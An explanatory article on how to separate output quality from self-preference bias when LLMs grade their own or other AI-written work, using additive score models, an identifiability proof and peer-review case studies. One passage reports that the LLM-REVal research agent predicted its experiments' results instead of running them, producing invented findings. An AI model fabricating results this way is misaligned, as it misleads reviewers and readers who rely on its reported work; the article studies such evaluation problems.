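# When AI Systems Write and Grade the Same Work: Separating Output Quality from Judge Favouritism

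## How AI models came to grade their own work

A large language model (LLM) is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. People first used LLMs to write answers, summaries, code and letters. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have also used them to assess such work, a practice they call LLM-as-a-judge. The user gives an ordinary LLM a task, one or more outputs produced for that task and some criteria, and the model returns a verdict, usually with reasons. The model or person that produced an output is the generator and the one that assesses it is the judge, and the same model can be both.

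AI grading is attractive because human ratings of chatbots are slow and expensive to collect. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences in over 80% of cases, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That result did much to gain the method acceptance. But the figure is an average over many comparisons, so a judge could agree with people most of the time and still favour its own answers whenever they were among the candidates.

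### Three ways to ask for a verdict

A judge can score one output (pointwise), choose between two (pairwise) or rank several (listwise). *From Generation to Judgment* (2024) treats all three formats as a single function, R = J(C₁, …, Cₙ), in which the judge J takes n candidate outputs and returns a result R. Given one travel blog post, the judge might award it 8 out of 10. Given two posts written to the same prompt, it names the better one or declares a tie. Given five, it puts them in order. In any format, the user can also supply a reference solution. When Zheng and colleagues did this for maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 3 of 20 cases, down from 14 of 20 without the reference.

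Pointwise grading, which scores outputs one at a time, takes twenty calls to the judge for twenty outputs. Pairwise grading takes far more, because preferences can be circular (A over B, B over C, C over A), so a sorting procedure cannot safely skip pairs. Twenty outputs make 190 pairs, or 380 calls if the judge sees each pair in both orders to check for position bias, since many judges favour whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues swapped the order of two very similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict 65% of the time, and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that pairwise verdicts agree better with human ones, since each output gives the judge something to measure the other against. However, judges also reward length and tone more when comparing pairs, while pointwise scores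 are easier to inflate with text designed to fool the judge.

The format also determines which errors a dataset can contain. If a judge adds one point to everything it grades, its pointwise scores will all be a point too high, but its pairwise choices and rankings will not change, because every output gains the same point. A judge that adds a point only to its own outputs distorts the results in all three formats.

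### Where the same model stands on both sides

AI models first graded their own work in benchmarks. Zheng and colleagues introduced MT-bench, a set of 80 conversational questions that chatbots answer and an LLM grades. GPT-4 was one of the chatbots and also the main grader. The same month, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gave GPT-4's grades their own column in a public ranking, next to a column based on human votes. A later benchmark, Arena-Hard-Auto, used GPT-4-Turbo as its default judge. Its developers checked for favouritism and reported in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) that GPT models ranked slightly higher under this judge than under human preference, and that Claude models ranked lower.

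Developers often improve an LLM by giving each output a numerical reward and adjusting the model to get higher rewards. These rewards usually come from a separate evaluator, as *CriticGen* (2026) points out. It instead proposes a single model that scores its current answer, diagnoses the weaknesses, suggests a fix and rewrites the answer under the same criteria. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes a similar merger in a flagship model, with one network trained to generate and judge together. By DeepSeek's own assessment, this produced "highly robust scoring" from only a small set of human annotations. If such a judge did overrate its own habits, training would reinforce them.

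In hiring, a model can end up grading its own work without anyone planning it. An applicant might use GPT-4o to polish her résumé, and the employer might use GPT-4o to screen the résumés it receives. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reproduced this situation under controlled conditions.

Peer review, in which researchers assess each other's papers before publication, supplies both open and hidden cases of AI models grading AI-written work. The open ones are experiments. *The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system that writes research papers from start to finish and a reviewer, built on GPT-4o, that scores them. Its developers validated the reviewer against human scores on 500 papers from the 2022 edition of ICLR, a large machine-learning conference. Those papers predate ChatGPT, so the validation doesn't show how the reviewer treats machine-written work.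 *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that required an AI system as the first author of every paper. Three LLMs, OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reviewed all 253 complete submissions. GPT models had also contributed to 62.5% of the accepted papers, and Claude and Gemini models to a third each.

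At ordinary conferences, authors and reviewers do not reliably disclose whether they used an LLM, or which one. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) estimates from word frequencies that 26.65% of reviews and 3.31% of papers at the latest ICLR in its data contained a substantial share of LLM text. For ICLR 2026, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) uses a different detector, which labelled 15,899 of 75,800 reviews (21%) as AI-generated. The two percentages come from different tools and thresholds, so they do not show a trend. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports an anonymous survey of reviewers at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, in which 22.5% of those whose assigned policy prohibited LLMs said they had used one anyway. Some "human review" labels based on conference records are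 therefore probably wrong.

### The first reports of self-preference

Researchers have suspected LLM judges of favouring their own answers since the method was introduced. Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology and tested for it by comparing how often each of six models won under LLM judges and under human judges, excluding ties. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than humans did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. However, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude-v1 also favoured some other models. Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not determine whether the bias existed, because their data were limited and the differences were small. They added that a proper test is difficult because it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

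Most later work calls the effect self-preference, but definitions differ on whether they account for output quality. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) uses the term for a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. Taken literally, that includes a judge that prefers its own answers because they are better. Panickssery and colleagues, who went on to test whether judges recognise their own text, exclude this case in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. They count a judge's higher scores for its own outputs as self-preference only when human annotators consider the outputs equal in quality.

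Some recent measurements don't separate favouritism from quality. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) examined judges that handle both images and text, and found that they tended to give their own responses higher average scores than they gave those of the other models tested. Bias could produce this pattern, but so could differences in the quality of the responses. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) raises the same objection to comparisons in which a model judges its own text against another's, since the model may have written the better text.

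### A teacher who marks only her own child

Suppose a teacher marks only her own child's essays. After ten essays, the average mark is 85 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 10 points and a standard error of about 3. After a thousand essays, the standard error is about 0.3, so the average is known almost exactly, but the extra essays don't show why it is 85. The child may deserve 85, or may deserve 75 and have a teacher who adds ten points to everyone's work or only to her own child's. Any mixture of these explanations fits the marks equally well.

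The rough average after ten essays is an estimation problem, which more data solves, but the question still open after a thousand is one of identification. A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the given kind would determine its value under the researcher's stated assumptions. This teacher's favouritism is not identified from her marks, however many she gives. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent case for an LLM judge. If the judge is biased toward long answers and nobody has collected unbiased human ratings, more judged examples only make the biased estimate more precise. A narrow confidence interval around such a score is therefore no evidence that the score measures what its user wants to measure.

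Another difficulty is confounding, where something affects both the supposed cause and the outcome, making them look causally linked when they may not be. Suppose children whose work is marked by their own mother, a teacher, get higher marks than other children. The mother's education helped her become a teacher, and it may also have made her child a better writer. The high marks could then come from her education, even if she marked with perfect fairness. Similarly, in LLM evaluation, developers tend to choose a strong model as judge, and strong models also tend to write good outputs, so strength alone can lead judges to rate their own outputs highly. Frauen and colleagues describe a confounder with the opposite effect. If a system sends its harder queries to a larger model, the logs can make the larger model look worse.

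Learning more about the teacher requires a comparison group, in this case essays by her child's classmates. Her marks on those essays show how she marks when family cannot sway her. They are not enough on their own, because her child may really write better than the others. So a colleague with no child in the class marks all the essays too. If the teacher's marks are 4 points above the colleague's on the classmates' essays and 10 points above on her own child's, general generosity accounts for 4 of the 10 points, and the other 6 may be favouritism. This assumes that both teachers look for the same things in an essay. If the mother values wit and her child is witty, some of those 6 points reflect her taste.

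### Four things inside one score

The same components appear when the judge is a model. Output quality is how well an output meets the standard the evaluation is meant to apply, whoever judges it. For code, the standard might be that the program passes its tests. People may disagree about the standard for an essay, in which case the essay's quality is no more definite than the standard.

Leniency is a judge's tendency to score all outputs high or low, whoever wrote them. The Agents4Science reviewers differed widely in leniency. On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave the submissions an average of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. All three read the same papers under the same instructions, so differences in the papers cannot explain the spread. Simple favouritism also seems an unlikely explanation, because GPT-5, the harshest reviewer, came from the model family that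 had contributed to the most accepted papers. GPT-5 could still have been slightly less harsh on its own family's work, but the overall averages would not show this.

Own-model favouritism is the extra credit a judge gives an output because its own model produced it, beyond what quality and the judge's general leniency explain. Preference for AI writing is the extra credit AI judges give to machine-written text in general, whichever model wrote it. If GPT-4o prefers its own version of a résumé to an equally good original by the applicant, either bias could be the cause. If it instead compares its version with an equally good one by Meta's Llama, both are machine-written, so a consistent preference for its own suggests own-model favouritism. Replacing the judge with a model from another developer should remove much of the own-model favouritism, but if all such judges share a preference for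 AI writing, human writers would still be at a disadvantage.

An LLM judge may favour its own work because it prefers familiar text. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* links verdicts to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a given model. The LLM judges in that study rated low-perplexity text more generously than human evaluators did, whether or not the judge had written it. A model's own outputs almost always have low perplexity for that model, so this preference would look like favouritism towards its own work. It could also benefit a sibling model trained on similar data, or a person who writes in the same predictable way.

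## Why the scores alone cannot separate quality from favouritism

### The parts of a score

An additive model treats a score as the sum of its parts. In this model, the average score that judge j gives to generator g is

S(j, g) = μ + q(g) + l(j) + f(j)·[j = g]

The constant μ is the score an average judge would give average work. The term q(g) is how far the generator's quality lies above or below that average, l(j) is the judge's leniency on the same scale, and f(j) is the judge's favouritism towards its own model. The bracket [j = g] equals 1 when judge and generator are the same model and 0 otherwise, so favouritism affects the score only when a model grades its own work. The equation leaves out random variation between outputs, which averages out over many of them.

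Real judges are more complicated than the short equation assumes. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) adds a term for favouritism towards other models in the judge's own family. It also lets judges differ in how strongly their scores respond to quality, since some give almost everything a 7 or an 8. Both changes add unknowns, so the short equation is the easiest case for inferring favouritism from the scores.

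When model A grades its own work, the equation becomes S(A, A) = μ + q(A) + l(A) + f(A). Even a researcher who knew μ would have one equation with three unknowns. Having A grade more of its own essays would make the estimate of S(A, A) more precise, but it would not add a second equation.

### Two worlds with the same scores

Suppose models A and B grade their own and each other's work on a ten-point scale, with μ = 6. The table shows two hypothetical cases. In the first, A writes good work and judges it fairly. In the second, A's work is weaker and A inflates the scores it gives itself.

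| | A is a fair judge | A is a partial judge |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of A's work | +2 | +0.5 |
| Quality of B's work | 0 | 0 |
| Leniency of A | 0 | 0 |
| Leniency of B | −1.5 | 0 |
| Favouritism of A | 0 | +1.5 |
| Favouritism of B | +1.5 | 0 |
| A's score for A's work | 8 | 8 |
| A's score for B's work | 6 | 6 |
| B's score for A's work | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| B's score for B's work | 6 | 6 |

If A grades only its own work, the only score is the 8. It could be 6 + 2, where the 2 comes from the quality of the work, or 6 + 0.5 + 1.5, where the 0.5 comes from quality and the 1.5 from favouritism. The difference matters to a company deciding whether to pay more for A than for B, because A's work is two points better than B's in the first case and only half a point better in the second.

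### What each comparison cancels

An obvious next step is to have A grade B's work too. Subtracting one score from the other gives

S(A, A) − S(A, B) = q(A) − q(B) + f(A)

The difference between the two scores excludes A's leniency, which raised both equally, but it still combines the quality gap between the two generators with A's favouritism. The 2-point difference in the table is all quality if A is fair, but 0.5 points of quality and 1.5 of favouritism if A is partial. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) makes this objection to studies that measure self-preference by comparing a judge's win rates for its own answers with its win rates for other models' answers.

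A difference in quality can also hide favouritism or exaggerate it. Spiliopoulou and colleagues simulated a judge that always added 0.25 to its own outputs' scores, and varied only how good those outputs were. When the judge's outputs were worse than the others, the bonus made up part of the shortfall, so the two groups had similar average scores. When its outputs were better, the gap in scores was much larger than the bonus. The researchers also had nine real models grade each other. Most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.0 on a scale that ends at 1, and a few models appeared to rate themselves higher, but the researchers found no clear criterion for when such a pattern indicates bias.

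The alternative is to keep the output fixed and change the judge. If A and B both grade A's work, then

S(A, A) − S(B, A) = l(A) − l(B) + f(A)

Both judges read the same text, so subtracting one score from the other removes the effect of quality but not any difference in leniency. In the table, A scores its own work 1.5 points higher than B does. Either A favours its own work by 1.5 points or B is harsh by 1.5 points. Replacing B with a human expert leaves the same problem, because people and LLMs may differ in how generously they score.

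Ranking can remove differences in leniency, because even a generous judge has to put one answer first and another last. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight LLM judges ranked answers to medical questions, including answers from their own models. The average judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the rest of the panel did. Some of that gap comes from the other judges, because a judge that moves its own answer up the list pushes others down. If all eight were equally partial, each would be raising its own answer by about 1.07 places, and the other judges' favouritism would account for the remaining 0.15. The 1.22 gap also includes any difference in taste, since a model may write the kind of answer that it would rate highly whoever wrote it.

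The fourth score in the table, B's grade for its own work, allows one more subtraction. A rates its own work 2 points above B's, while B rates A's work 0.5 points above its own. The difference between those gaps is 1.5 points, which in the additive model equals f(A) + f(B), because quality and leniency cancel. The four scores therefore show 1.5 points of favouritism in total, but not whether A or B is responsible, and the two columns of the table give opposite answers. A third model that both wrote and judged would provide the missing equation, if the additive model holds.

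### Why more comparisons do not help

Many evaluations record only which of two answers the judge preferred. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove that these preferences have the same ambiguity as scores. They studied bias towards elaborate answers, but their argument also applies to bias based on who wrote the answer.

They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a record of wins and losses into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. With two terms added for bias, the probability that the judge prefers answer a to answer b is

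P(a beats b) = σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ)

Here θ is an answer's quality, and x is 1 if the answer is elaborate and 0 if it is terse. The coefficient c is the judge's bias towards elaboration, κ is its bias towards the answer shown first, and the function σ converts any number into a probability. A researcher who could estimate c from the verdicts could subtract it and report θ as "debiased" quality.

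The proof that this fails takes a few lines. Choose any number δ, add it to the quality of every elaborate answer, and subtract it from c. The elaborate answers are now better and the judge is less biased. Substituting the new values gives

(θₐ + δxₐ) − (θ_b + δx_b) + (c − δ)(xₐ − x_b) + κ = θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ

The right-hand side is unchanged, so every possible verdict has the same probability as before. Since δ can be any number, infinitely many combinations of quality and bias fit the verdicts equally well. For each answer, the comparisons determine only its apparent quality, θ + cx, relative to the other answers. They also determine κ, because the judge sees each pair in both orders and any preference for the first position shows up when the answers swap places.

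Xu and colleagues checked the result on real judges using the profile likelihood. For each of several values of c, they found the qualities and κ that best fit the verdicts and recorded how probable the verdicts were under that fit. If the verdicts contained evidence about c, the fit would get worse as c moved away from its best value. Statisticians measure this loss of fit in nats, and a loss of one nat means the observed verdicts are about 2.7 times less probable.

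The test covered 48 pools of answers, with three pools for each combination of four judges and four pool sizes. The loss was 0.0000 nats in all 48. The smallest pools held 16 answers and 240 ordered comparisons, and the largest held 80 answers and 6,320 comparisons. That is about 26 times as many comparisons, but the additional data provided no evidence about c, so the problem is not just a small sample. The proof guarantees this result, so the zeros are a check on the algebra and the software rather than a separate discovery about LLMs.

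The test gives a misleading result if the qualities cannot readjust when c changes. Xu and colleagues ran it this way in an earlier version, and the fit got much worse, as if the verdicts contained evidence about the bias. They dismiss that number as meaningless because the combinations of quality and bias are equivalent only when the qualities readjust.

### Where a "debiased" score comes from

Statistical software will still print an estimate of c for such data. Bayesian methods combine the data with a prior, an assumption about which values are plausible before anyone has seen a verdict. Xu and colleagues used a common prior, under which qualities and biases are probably close to zero. They show that the estimate is then

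ĉ = λN·Cov(φ, x) / (λN·Var(x) + 1/τ²)

where N is the number of answers, φ is apparent quality, λ sets how strongly the prior pulls qualities towards zero, and τ sets how large a bias it allows. The important part is Cov(φ, x), the covariance, which measures how far elaborate answers appear better than terse ones. The formula assigns that entire apparent advantage to bias, apart from a small reduction that depends on τ.

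For example, suppose half of 30 answers are elaborate, and those score one point higher on average than the rest. With the settings Xu and colleagues used (λ = 1 and 1/τ² = 0.1), the estimated bias is 0.99 points. The estimate is the same whether the judge favours padding or the elaborate answers really are a point better.

Such a correction works when its assumption is true. Xu and colleagues built answers about the Moon from true and false statements and added authoritative-sounding clauses with no content to some of them, so that elaboration was almost unrelated to quality. They then measured the share of the five best answers that a ranking recovered. The correction raised this share by between 0.20 and 0.32 for five inexpensive judges, including Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini. It made no difference for most of the strongest judges, whose rankings already recovered all five. But on SummEval,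 a collection of summaries with human ratings, people gave longer summaries higher scores, and correcting for length lowered the share from 0.52 to 0.43.

In simulations, the correction helped when the correlation between elaboration and true quality was low but did harm when it was higher. The threshold ranged from 0.22 to 0.60 depending on the setting, so no single value applies generally.

### The same proof with authorship

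To apply the proof to favouritism, let x be 1 if the judge's own model wrote the answer and 0 if another model did. Then c is own-model favouritism. Xu and colleagues list this as a feature their model could include, but did not test it experimentally. The proof works whatever x represents, as long as every answer has its own unknown quality and a single fixed value of x. For one judge, authorship meets both conditions, because the judge's model either wrote a given answer or did not. A researcher can therefore add δ to the quality of every answer the judge wrote, subtract δ from its favouritism, and predict exactly the same verdicts. In the table of two worlds, δ is 1.5.

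Correcting for self-preference with the usual prior assumes that the judge's model writes no better than the others in the pool. That will often be false if the judge is a strong model, and the "debiased" ranking would then place the judge's model lower than its writing deserves.

With several judges, the proof no longer applies in this form, because an answer by A counts as the judge's own when A grades it and as someone else's when B does. But if A and B wrote all the answers, one ambiguity remains. The scores stay the same if the quality of everything A wrote rises by δ, A's favouritism falls by δ and B's rises by δ. This is why the four scores in the table determined only the sum of A's and B's favouritism.

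### Giving one quality two values

Xu and colleagues propose varying x while keeping quality the same. In their paired rendering design, each set of statements about the Moon appears twice, once in a terse version and once with the empty clauses added, and the analysis gives both versions the same θ. When the judge compares the two, θ cancels and only c + κ is left. We can no longer add δ to the elaborate answers, because that would give one set of statements two different qualities.

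In the same 48 pools, the verdicts contained 0.0000 nats of evidence about c when the analysis treated the versions as separate answers. When it paired them, the evidence came to 10.8 nats with 8 sets of statements, 30.8 with 15, 75.3 with 25 and 172.7 with 40. Once c was identified, collecting more data increased the evidence, as researchers usually expect.

The 172.7 nats come from the researchers' knowledge that the two versions have equal quality, since both analyses used the same verdicts. Xu and colleagues could be confident of that equality because they wrote the extra clauses to add no content. If the clauses had made the answers clearer, the design would have counted the improvement as bias. Authorship is harder to pair than length because it requires an answer by the judge's model and an equally good answer by another author.

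Their other proposal helps a user decide whether to trust the correction, though it does not identify c. The user collects a few trusted verdicts, called anchors, from people or a much stronger judge, and applies the correction only if it agrees with the anchors at least as well as the uncorrected ranking does. In 6,000 trials with five anchors, this rule applied a harmful correction twice, and with ten or more anchors it never did. But with 40 anchors it applied only 59% of the corrections that would have helped.

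None of this mathematics is new, and Xu and colleagues write that it would not surprise a psychometrician. Specialists in educational testing have long separated the severity of examiners from the ability of candidates by choosing which examiners see which scripts. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* shows that people who debias LLM judges have been reporting an assumption as though it were a measurement. When a quantity cannot be identified, researchers can sometimes still find a range of possible values, using methods that Frauen and colleagues point to.

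### Agents4Science as a real case

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference where AI models both wrote and reviewed the papers, is a large and unusually open example of closed-loop data. It excluded work done primarily by humans and let authors use any AI model.

GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored the same 253 papers, so paper quality can't explain the differences between their averages. Gemini's average of 4.23 is 1.93 points above GPT-5's 2.30, a gap that reflects leniency and any favouritism the two had for their own families. Favouritism is unlikely to change the gap much. If both reviewers added half a point to papers their own family contributed to, and submissions had the same mix of models as accepted papers (62.5% with GPT contributions and 33.3% with Gemini contributions), the true difference in leniency would be about 2.1 points instead of 1.9.

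The organisers' preparation would not necessarily have removed such a difference. Bianchi and colleagues tested the reviewers on papers from two editions of ICLR and refined the instructions until the AI scores correlated as well as possible with human ones. Correlation measures whether two reviewers order and space papers similarly, so it stays the same if one of them adds two points to every score. At the conference, the average correlation between pairs of AI reviewers was 0.48, so they also disagreed considerably about which papers were better.

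#### Favouritism by model family

The scores could reveal family favouritism if a researcher knew which models had written each paper. Papers by Claude would show how GPT-5's and Gemini's scores differ when neither is grading its own family's work. Suppose GPT-5 scored those papers 1.9 points below Gemini on average, but scored papers by GPT models only 1.6 points below. Comparing the two judges on the same papers removes the effect of paper quality, and comparing the two gaps removes the difference in the judges' general leniency. The remaining 0.3 points would be GPT-5's favouritism towards its family, or a preference for its family's writing style.

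The public data make this difficult. The table in Agents4Science's *Paper Submissions* has columns for the AI and human reviews, the paper's topic, whether it was accepted and how much of the work AI did, but none for the author's model. A researcher would have to collect the models from the papers themselves. Of the 48 accepted papers, 27% credit more than one model, which leaves about 35 with a single one. Restricting the analysis to accepted papers would also distort it, because the reviewers' scores helped decide which papers were accepted. Even complete records would usually identify only the author's model family, such as GPT, and not whether it was the exact version that did the reviewing.

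#### Preference for AI writing

The scores alone cannot show whether the reviewers prefer machine-written papers in general. Suppose GPT-5 adds half a point to any paper with an AI as its main author. The conference required every paper to have an AI main author, so GPT-5's scores would look exactly like those of a reviewer who is half a point more lenient. Detecting the preference requires scores for human-written papers too. *LLM-REVal* (2025) included such papers, and every AI reviewer it tested gave higher average scores to the LLM-written ones, though those could also have been better papers.

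The conference data contain a partial substitute, because AI's share of the writing varied between papers. Authors graded AI's share of the work from A (at least 95% human) to D (at least 95% AI) at each of four stages, including writing the manuscript. A researcher could check whether AI reviewers scored papers higher when AI had done more of the writing. But the grades are self-reported, and AI's share of the writing is confounded with the paper's quality, because human involvement probably affected quality too. Papers with a D at every stage made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers, which Bianchi and colleagues take as a sign that better work tended to have more human input.

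#### The human check

Human experts could have supplied an outside measure of quality, but the organisers asked them to review only the 79 papers whose three AI scores averaged 4.0 or more. The experts did not see the AI reviews, so the reviews could not sway them. But the other 174 papers have no human scores, so nobody can tell whether the AI reviewers rejected good work or were harsher on some kinds of author than an expert would have been.

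Selection also affects comparisons among the 79. A paper can reach an average of 4.0 because it is good or because the AI reviewers happened to overrate it, so a group chosen for high AI scores will contain more than its share of overrated papers. Suppose that, across all 253 papers, the experts' scores would have had the same average as the three AI reviewers' combined scores (3.18), the same spread, and a correlation of 0.3 with them. An expert would then give a paper with an AI average of 4.5 a score of about 3.6, nearly a full point lower, even without any leniency or favouritism from the AI reviewers.

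The blog post *can ai replace human paper reviewers* reports a gap of about this size, with AI scores about one point higher than human scores on average. The public reviews were collected and analysed with AI tools. The gap might mean that AI reviewers are generous, but selection alone could also produce it. The AI reviewers' confidence ratings do not help identify the overrated papers, because all 751 AI reviews in the analysis reported the maximum confidence, 5 out of 5.

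Choosing papers with high AI scores also complicates the comparison between AI reviewers. Bianchi and colleagues report that, on the 79 papers, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. GPT-5 was the harshest of the three, which would offset some of the inflation from this selection, so it may look closer to the experts than it would on a random sample. The point differences also combine leniency with disagreement about which papers are good, so Gemini might rank the papers sensibly and still differ most from the expert.

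The experts may also have applied a different standard. Risa Wechsler, an astrophysicist who reviewed for the conference, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but neither interesting nor important (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*, 2025). An AI reviewer that gave more weight to technical correctness would score such papers higher than she did, even without favouring AI authors. It would score a correct but dull paper by a human just as highly, but the conference had no such papers to check this against.

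## What a comparison group of human-written work adds

### Separating one model's favouritism from the other's

The scores that models A and B gave to their own and each other's work put their combined favouritism at 1.5 points, but did not show which model was responsible. Work that neither model wrote can settle this. Suppose both models also grade a set of essays by people. In the additive model, their average scores are

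S(A, H) = μ + q(H) + l(A)

S(B, H) = μ + q(H) + l(B)

where H stands for the human writers. Neither judge wrote the essays, so neither line contains a favouritism term, and subtracting one from the other leaves l(A) − l(B), the difference in leniency. On A's own work, A's score minus B's equals l(A) − l(B) + f(A). Subtracting the gap on human work from the gap on A's work therefore gives

f(A) = [S(A, A) − S(B, A)] − [S(A, H) − S(B, H)]

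Swapping A and B in the formula gives f(B). The next table shows the two earlier hypothetical cases that produced the same four scores, assuming that the human essays are one point below average quality.

| | A is a fair judge | A is a partial judge |
|---|---|---|
| A's score for the human essays | 5 | 5 |
| B's score for the human essays | 3.5 | 5 |
| Difference in leniency | 1.5 | 0 |
| Favouritism of A | 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 | 1.5 − 0 = 1.5 |
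| Favouritism of B | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

We can tell the two cases apart from B's score for the human essays. If both judges grade the same essays, the essays' quality cancels out, so they need not be as good as the models' work. Once we know f(A), we can also work out how much of the 2-point lead A gave its own work over B's comes from quality.

This assumes that neither model raises or lowers a score because a human wrote the text. Suppose judge j gives any AI-written text h(j) extra points, whichever model wrote it. The formula for A then gives f(A) + h(A) − h(B), and the formula for B gives f(B) + h(B) − h(A). If A adds 1 point to all AI writing and B adds 0.4, the formulas overstate A's favouritism by 0.6 points and understate B's by the same amount.

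If both judges add the same amount, h cancels and both favouritism estimates are correct. The shared preference then goes undetected, because it raises the score of every AI-written text under every AI judge, as better writing would. A researcher who used these scores to test whether the models write better than people would mistake all of h for better writing.

### AI and human writers, AI and human judges

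To detect a preference that AI judges share, we need a judge who may not share it, usually a person. Having human and AI judges each score both human and AI writing gives a table with four cells, shown below with invented scores. Sharma and colleagues' peer-review data can be divided the same way, with papers as the writing and reviews as the judging.

| | AI judge | Human judge | Gap between judges |
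|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text | 7.4 | 6.1 | 1.3 |
| Human-written text | 6.6 | 6.2 | 0.4 |

Let a be the extra credit the AI judge gives AI text, and p the extra credit the human judge gives human text. Both judges read the same texts in each row, so quality cancels within the row. The gap in the top row is the difference in leniency plus a, and the gap in the bottom row is the same difference minus p. Subtracting the bottom gap from the top one gives the difference-in-differences:

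1.3 − 0.4 = 0.9 = a + p

So 0.9 points is the sum of the AI judge's favouritism for AI text and the human judge's favouritism for human text. This is the same equation as for A and B, with a person in B's place, and again the sum doesn't determine how much each judge contributes. All 0.9 points could come from the AI judge if people are neutral, or from people if the AI judge is neutral.

The choice between these readings also affects which texts we conclude are better. The AI judge scored the AI texts 0.8 points higher than the human ones, and that lead equals the quality gap plus a. If a = 0.9, the AI texts are 0.1 points worse. If a = 0, they are 0.8 points better. If a = 0.5 and p = 0.4, they are 0.3 points better. As long as neither judge is biased against its own side, the quality gap must lie between −0.1 and 0.8. This range is wide, but it rules out the AI texts being a full point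 better.

The subtraction also assumes that both judges use the scale in the same way. Suppose the AI texts are one point better than the human-written ones. The AI judge scores them one point higher, but the human judge, who rarely strays from 6, scores them only half a point higher. The difference-in-differences is then 0.5, even though neither judge shows favouritism. Rescaling the scores so that both judges have the same spread helps, unless favouritism contributed to the spread.

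### Two opposite gaps from AI reviewers

Many studies include both AI and human texts but use only AI judges, often just one. The difference between the two groups' scores then combines the quality gap with any favouritism by the judge, and we cannot separate the two from the scores alone. Two studies of AI peer review found score differences in opposite directions.

*LLM-REVal* simulated a conference. It took 100 human-written ICLR submissions, ten on each of ten topics, and gave their keywords to a research agent, a program that used two DeepSeek models to plan and write papers. DeepSeek-R1, which had also supplied the ideas for the AI papers, was then used for every role in the review process. It gave the AI papers an average of 6.21 out of 10 and the human papers 5.94. Because both averages were close to the pass mark of 6, the 0.28 gap had a large effect on acceptance, with 78% of AI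 papers passing against 49% of human ones.

To save time, the research agent that wrote the AI papers predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them. Readers who knew this would rate the papers far lower, so the human papers may well be better. But a reviewer that misses invented results would also overrate a human paper that contained them, so missing them is not necessarily a sign of favouring AI.

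The researchers also asked people to compare AI and human papers without telling them which was which. Each of 15 pairs went to two annotators. In the 30 judgements, annotators preferred the human paper 17 times (56.7%) and the AI paper 10 times (33.3%), with three ties. If they had no preference, a split at least that uneven would occur about a quarter of the time. The researchers had also picked the 15 pairs in which the AI paper outscored the human one by the most, so selection alone made some disagreement with people likely, as it did for the 79 Agents4Science papers. The annotators also saw the human papers without figures or appendices.

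A further test used other AI reviewers on three of the topics, which provides the scores needed to apply the formula for f(A). DeepSeek-R1 scored the AI papers 0.26 points above the human ones, compared with 0.18 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for a small Gemini model. DeepSeek's favouritism towards papers by its own family is therefore 0.26 − 0.18 = 0.08 points with GPT-4o as the second judge, and 0.26 − 0.35 = −0.09 with Gemini. These figures give little sign of family favouritism, though the samples were small. Most of the gap was common to all three reviewers, and could reflect either a shared preference for AI writing or a correct judgement that the AI papers read better.

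*LLM-REVal* offers one piece of evidence that AI judges prefer machine-like text. When an LLM rephrased 40% of the text of some human papers without changing their content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. However, rephrasing can also make a paper clearer. The starting average was also below the 5.94 average for all human papers. If the researchers chose these papers for their low scores, some of the rise would have happened even if the papers had been rescored unchanged.

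*An AI-Driven Open-Access Platform for Human and AI Scientists* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite gap. Their platform, AiraXiv, handled submissions to ICAIS 2025, a conference on AI scientists that received 82 AI-generated and 32 human-written papers. Three AI reviewers scored each paper, and a human expert made the final decision. The experts accepted 31.7% of the AI papers and 50.0% of the human ones. The AI reviewers also gave the AI papers lower average scores, among both accepted and rejected papers. Pan and colleagues take this as a sign that the AI reviewers did not systematically favour AI writing.

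But if AI papers were a full point worse and the reviewers added 0.4 to each, the AI papers would still score 0.6 points lower. The experts' decisions suggest that the AI papers were weaker. Comparing accepted papers with accepted papers, and rejected with rejected, is meant to hold quality constant, but a yes-or-no decision is too coarse for that. If AI papers were weaker on average, more of the accepted ones would have barely met the standard for acceptance, and the rejected ones would have been further below it. AI papers would then score lower in both groups even with generous reviewers. And if the experts saw the AI reviews before deciding, their decisions are not an independent measure of quality.

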